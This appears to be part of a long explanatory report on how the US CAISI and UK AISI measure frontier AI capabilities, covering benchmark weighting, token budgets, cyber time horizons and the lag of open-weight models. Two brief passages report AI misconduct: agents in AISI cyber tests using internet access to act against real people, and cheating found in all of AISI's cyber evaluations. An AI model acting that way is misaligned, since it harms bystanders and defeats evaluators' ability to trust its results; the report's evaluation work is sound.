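| CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| The other six benchmarks | 87.2% | 87.8% |

The three benchmarks in the top row account for half the total weight of the nine tests. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that aren't public, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks behind much of the gap.

Private tasks do have an important advantage, since developers can't easily train on them. The two software tests are consistent with the suspicion that public scores overstate V4's ability. It was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. However, SWE-Bench Verified tests bug fixing and PortBench tests translating whole programs, and V4 may be worse at translation. Several of the public tests are also too close to saturation to show a large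 gap. CAISI's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

A skeptic might also suspect an American agency of choosing tests that make Chinese models look weak. Lutnick said the 2025 evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and didn't select tests based on their results. This rules out one kind of bias, but a suite fixed in advance can still favour some models through the skills it covers and how it weights them. CAISI also reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival, which is some evidence of good faith.

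Another possible explanation is that CAISI ran V4 badly. To check this, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a basic error in running the model unlikely. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools, so the result doesn't establish whether CAISI's scaffold suits V4 on agent tasks, where two of the three large gaps appeared. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budgets. A better check would be to run V4 and Opus 4.6 on PortBench with a second scaffold and a larger budget.

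### GLM-5.2 and a changing suite

CAISI's next full evaluation covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, down from eight for V4.

The two Chinese models had very similar scores, even though CAISI's comparisons make it look as if the second had caught up rapidly. On seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reported for both, they were within about 2 points of each other. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% against V4's estimated 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to a model released about four months after GPT-5.

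In the meantime, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, in which models build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The new trend used 15 benchmarks instead of 16. Some of the two-month improvement may come from the choice of tests, which CAISI could check by scoring both models on the same suite.

The mathematics contests had become even less useful for comparing models by July. All five models scored between 95% and 100% on all three contests. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, a bigger difference than any between the models. The assessment also no longer included abstract reasoning, which left four domains instead of five, so mathematics' share would rise to a quarter if CAISI still weighted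 the domains equally.

On the separate scale CAISI fits for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. UK AISI also found the two models level on its short security tasks, but on long simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The estimated lag can therefore depend on task length, and CAISI's July suite had no comparably long attack.

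The American models in the July capability tests also ran without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers add around a model. This is the right way to measure the most each model can do. But the public gets these models with the filters on, while anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without them. The practical gap for an attacker may therefore be smaller than the gap in capability.

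In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future". By early December, NIST's list of the center's publications included no separate paper on the method, and the appendix to the July assessment was still the fullest description. The appendix explains how CAISI defines a frontier model and fits the trend lines, but not how partial scores, such as the share of hidden tests a program passes in PortBench, enter a formula designed for right and wrong answers. Outsiders also can't test other weights or check how much each benchmark contributes to the lag until CAISI publishes its task-level results.

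### What CAISI can publish

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model evaluations. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration implemented an executive order on AI, and CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally.

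US Senator Budd wrote to the White House that month, asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). According to the letter, the order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The head of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Secrecy can keep details of dangerous capabilities from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

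The pause ended for some kinds of report. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after completing it. Six days later it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. In November the center, by then renamed CAISSI, issued NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

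CAISI's reporting on Chinese models has narrowed, though. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, cited reports in August that CAISI had stopped publishing such results, and asked whether it would test future models for propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but not political content.

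All the model evaluations the center has listed since June are of Chinese models. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI's public findings on American models therefore come mainly from the comparison columns in its reports on Chinese ones. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

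## How the UK AI Security Institute and other public bodies report capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly reports each kind of task separately, rather than combining them all into one scale as CAISI does. It groups tasks by how much skill or time a person needs to complete them, and increasingly shows how results change with the token budget. Most of its detailed public results on token budgets concern cybersecurity. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested leading models since November 2023.

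### Domains, difficulty levels and human baselines

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) combines results from more than 30 AI systems. AISI sorts cybersecurity tasks into four levels, from tasks suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to tasks that usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI groups software tasks by how long they take a person. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed tasks of an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time.

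In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with experts who have PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The best models scored up to 60% higher than the biology experts, which works out to a score of about 61%. This comparison is easy to understand, but it can make a model sound closer to perfect than it is.

AISI wanted to show general trends, not compare particular models or developers, so many of its charts plot the best result so far. These lines can never fall, even when a newer model does worse than an older one. AISI also acknowledges that it may underestimate the most that models can do. Scaffolds are one possible reason. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, the best outside scaffold in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold.

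### Cyber time horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time horizon to a set of short, self-contained cybersecurity tasks. Task lengths come from timed expert attempts for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the horizon at an 80% success rate and limits each model attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

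In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months at the same success rate.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not measure their horizons precisely because its longest task takes a person 12 hours and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them with the limit, and always solved the sixth too when AISI removed it.

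These results explain why AISI keeps such a low cap. To find an 80% horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the success rate to drop below 80%. If a model succeeds 95% of the time on tasks of every length up to 12 hours, the results show only that its horizon is longer than 12 hours. The cap makes long tasks harder, and AISI says that without it, success rates are too high to calculate horizons at all. AISI accepts that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do so that it can measure horizons and compare them over time.

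### What changes at 50 million tokens

AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens anyway, in the article that described its power law relating tokens to human time. AISI fitted a logistic curve with a penalty against extreme values, which produces a finite horizon even when a model succeeds at nearly every task. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, AISI estimates that the same increase in token budget raises the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

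The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task in the suite AISI described in May, so it depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. It is better evidence that the 2-hour figure is far too low than that the horizon is exactly 14 hours.

The token budget rose 20-fold, but the horizon rose only 7-fold. Under AISI's power law, the horizon should have risen 20- to about 70-fold if tokens were the only limit. The models probably fail on long tasks for other reasons too, although the suite has so few long tasks that it might also understate the gain.

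The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For instance, if horizons double every 4 months at the smaller budget, they double every 2.5 months at the larger one. Over a year, they would grow 8-fold at the smaller budget and 28-fold at the larger.

A fixed token cap makes models comparable only at that cap. It understates the capability of newer models proportionally more, because in AISI's data they gain more from extra tokens. Officials still need results at the old cap for a consistent record of progress, and results at a larger one to judge what a well-funded attacker could do, so AISI has good reason to run the newest models at both.

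Harder tests are another way to keep strong models measurable without limiting their tokens. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The test is therefore already too easy to measure the upper limit of that model's ability. Because every run used the same network, the 12 successes are strong evidence that the model is reliable there but much weaker evidence about other networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as CAISI did in its tests of American models.

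Other test conditions have changed too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. In a few runs, agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most testing by October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The precautions are justified, but scores from before and after them may not be strictly comparable, even at the same token budget.

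### How far open-weight models trail

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Developers of closed models can monitor and block users or withdraw a model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes available without those protections.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested the two strongest open-weight candidates, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

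| | Short security tasks | The Last Ones (simulated attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 70 | 1, with 32 steps |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 10 |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 100 million |
| GLM-5.2 performed like | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

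AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. On the simulated attack, DeepSeek did worse than a model that was seven months older and not itself at the cyber frontier, so its lag there was longer than seven months, outside the new range. The range describes the best open model on each kind of test better than it describes both models.

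The method also measures the lag in large steps. GLM-5.2's lag is four months if Opus 4.6 is the best match and seven if Opus 4.5 is, because Anthropic released those two models three months apart. A small change in GLM-5.2's score could therefore move its lag by three months. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. This makes the match more convincing because it rules out the possibility that the two models reached similar overall scores by solving tasks of very different difficulty. The 70 short tasks include 43 at the two easier levels, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. A model that solved only the 43 easier tasks would score 61%, and so would one that solved 37 tasks from the lower three levels and 6 of the expert ones. An official worried about advanced attacks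 should treat two such models very differently.

AISI also repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open model still matched the same closed models. Increasing the token budget 20-fold can therefore change time horizons greatly without changing the lag in months between open and closed models, as long as both benefit about equally from the extra tokens.

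Even with equal token limits, models can differ greatly in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. Someone with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.5 or about 71 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help on tasks that DeepSeek solves occasionally, but not on those it has no chance of finishing. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so its own costs may have differed.

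AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, lower than the 6 to 10 months in other earlier estimates. AISI's claim that the gap has narrowed is best supported for cybersecurity, where it compares the new results with its own earlier tests. AISI also warns that the July result doesn't show whether open models will soon match the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

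### The joint test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next strong open-weight candidate. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to make it downloadable. They could run only a small selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Less than a week earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The 3-point difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores could come from a different set of runs or a change in the set-up, so the exact size of Kimi K3's lead is uncertain.

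ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and all of Kimi K3's 32% score came from intermediate stages. Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. A reader who saw only the percentage might assume that Kimi K3 had completed about a third of the tasks.

On The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which the average doesn't show. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. The true rate is very uncertain, though, because one success in ten runs is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also has no active defenders, and the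 attacker faces no penalty for raising an alarm.

The two institutes placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's cyber scale using only ExploitBench. Other models' positions are based on more tasks in more areas of security, so the institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. The wider margin allows for chance, but it may not allow for Kimi K3 being unusually good or bad at this one kind of task. The simulated attack is a useful check because it was not used in the estimate, and it also placed Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models.

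### What AISI is changing

Because of its findings on inference compute, AISI now evaluates leading models at several token budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks. It reports how reach (the share of tasks a model can solve) and reliability (how often it succeeds on those tasks) vary with the budget. AISI wants this to separate models that lack an ability from models that ran out of tokens.

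Two invented models with the same score on 100 tasks show how this works.

| | Reach | Reliability | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, 2.5 million tokens | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Model P, 50 million tokens | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Model Q, 2.5 million tokens | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Model Q, 50 million tokens | 70% | 90% | 63% |

At the smaller budget, both models have a success rate of 30%. P always solves the same 30 tasks and does no better with more tokens, so it probably can't solve the others with this scaffold. Q already solves 60 tasks some of the time, and with the larger budget it solves more tasks and solves them more reliably.

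AISI is also trying to define *minimum informative budgets*. It checks whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute, since a smaller budget would understate what the model can solve. The minimum will differ between models, so evaluators can't set it once and reuse it for every new release. For example, ten million tokens might be enough for one model but too few for another. Reach can also pause and rise again if a benchmark has many short tasks, many long ones and few in between.

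Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, which is expensive, so AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of large token budgets from cheaper runs. Cutting unnecessary runs could also help pay for large budgets. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduced a free tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. However, a success rate measured precisely at one budget may still rise at a larger one. A model that fails 20 times out of 20 at 2.5 million tokens might succeed every time at 20 million.

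Cheating can distort results at any budget. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs may give a model more opportunities to find a shortcut, so evaluators who report a rising capability curve should check how the model achieved its successes late in a run.

AISI has less power over what developers publish. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent for companies that build leading models, mainly in response to risks that now appear during development. AISI hopes to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it says it isn't trying to impose requirements, so developers can still choose whether to publish capability curves.

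### What each government's approach could miss

CAISI's fixed budgets are sometimes larger than AISI's. Its 1 million weighted tokens on security puzzles can amount to about 22 million ordinary tokens, nearly nine times AISI's cap for its long-running cyber series. The main difference is that AISI also runs tests at 50 million and 100 million tokens, so it has a better chance of noticing a model that improves only after using many tokens. CAISI could place such a model too low on its scale, and readers couldn't tell from the score.

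A combined score can also hide a dangerous strength in one domain. Suppose a new model scores 12 points higher than its predecessor in cybersecurity and no higher in three other domains. With equal weights, its average rises by only 3 points, which looks like an ordinary update. CAISI reduces this risk by publishing individual benchmark scores and a separate cyber scale, but a reader who looks only at the combined lag in months would miss the change.

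Reporting each domain separately can obscure a small improvement in all of them. Suppose another model is 3 points better in all four domains, and each measured difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. In any one domain, the gain is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If the errors are independent, the average of the four differences has a standard error of 1.25 points, so the same gain is 2.4 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. AISI's approach also leaves readers to decide how much each domain matters. This is reasonable for officials responsible for one kind of risk, but less helpful to someone who needs an overall ranking.

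### What other public bodies ask for

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, which coincided with the network's first guidance document.

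NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run automatically scored tests. It recommends that they report the reasoning effort setting, the number of attempts and how those attempts were combined, which can change the score a great deal. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each of five independent attempts, its expected score is 20% when the attempts are averaged, 67% when one correct attempt is enough, and 6% when most attempts must be correct.

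The network also suggests a sensible way to balance comparability against measuring each model's full capability. Evaluators should score every model's answers by the same rules, but they may vary the prompts and settings between models when measuring full capability. To avoid inflating a model's score, they should choose those settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. NAAIMES suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final test as a starting point. For small benchmarks, this leaves very few tasks to report on, and ExploitBench would have only 8 to 12.

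The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, so it mostly refers readers to AISI's work on inference scaling. It also leaves open whether using versions of a test that need less compute counts as good practice.

According to NAAIMES, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is externally valid if its results hold in real conditions. These requirements give developers good reasons to state their budgets, since nobody can reproduce an agent's score without knowing when the testers stopped it. A test with a small budget would also be weak evidence of what the agent can do for users with large budgets.

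*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute at ISED, recommends that evaluators publish their protocol, the model's settings and a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. It also recommends that they state whether a test represents someone who asks once or someone who tries hundreds of times. ISED accepts that evaluators must keep some material private, such as dangerous questions and ways around safeguards. A token budget seems safe to publish in most cases, because it reveals neither.

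France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first decide which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and investigate further only if those find something. This saves money, but a light test may miss an ability that appears only after tens of millions of tokens. Singapore's institute focuses on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, and measures how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Japan and South Korea take part in the network's shared work. AISI says the members will next focus particularly on agents, for which the token budget usually matters most.
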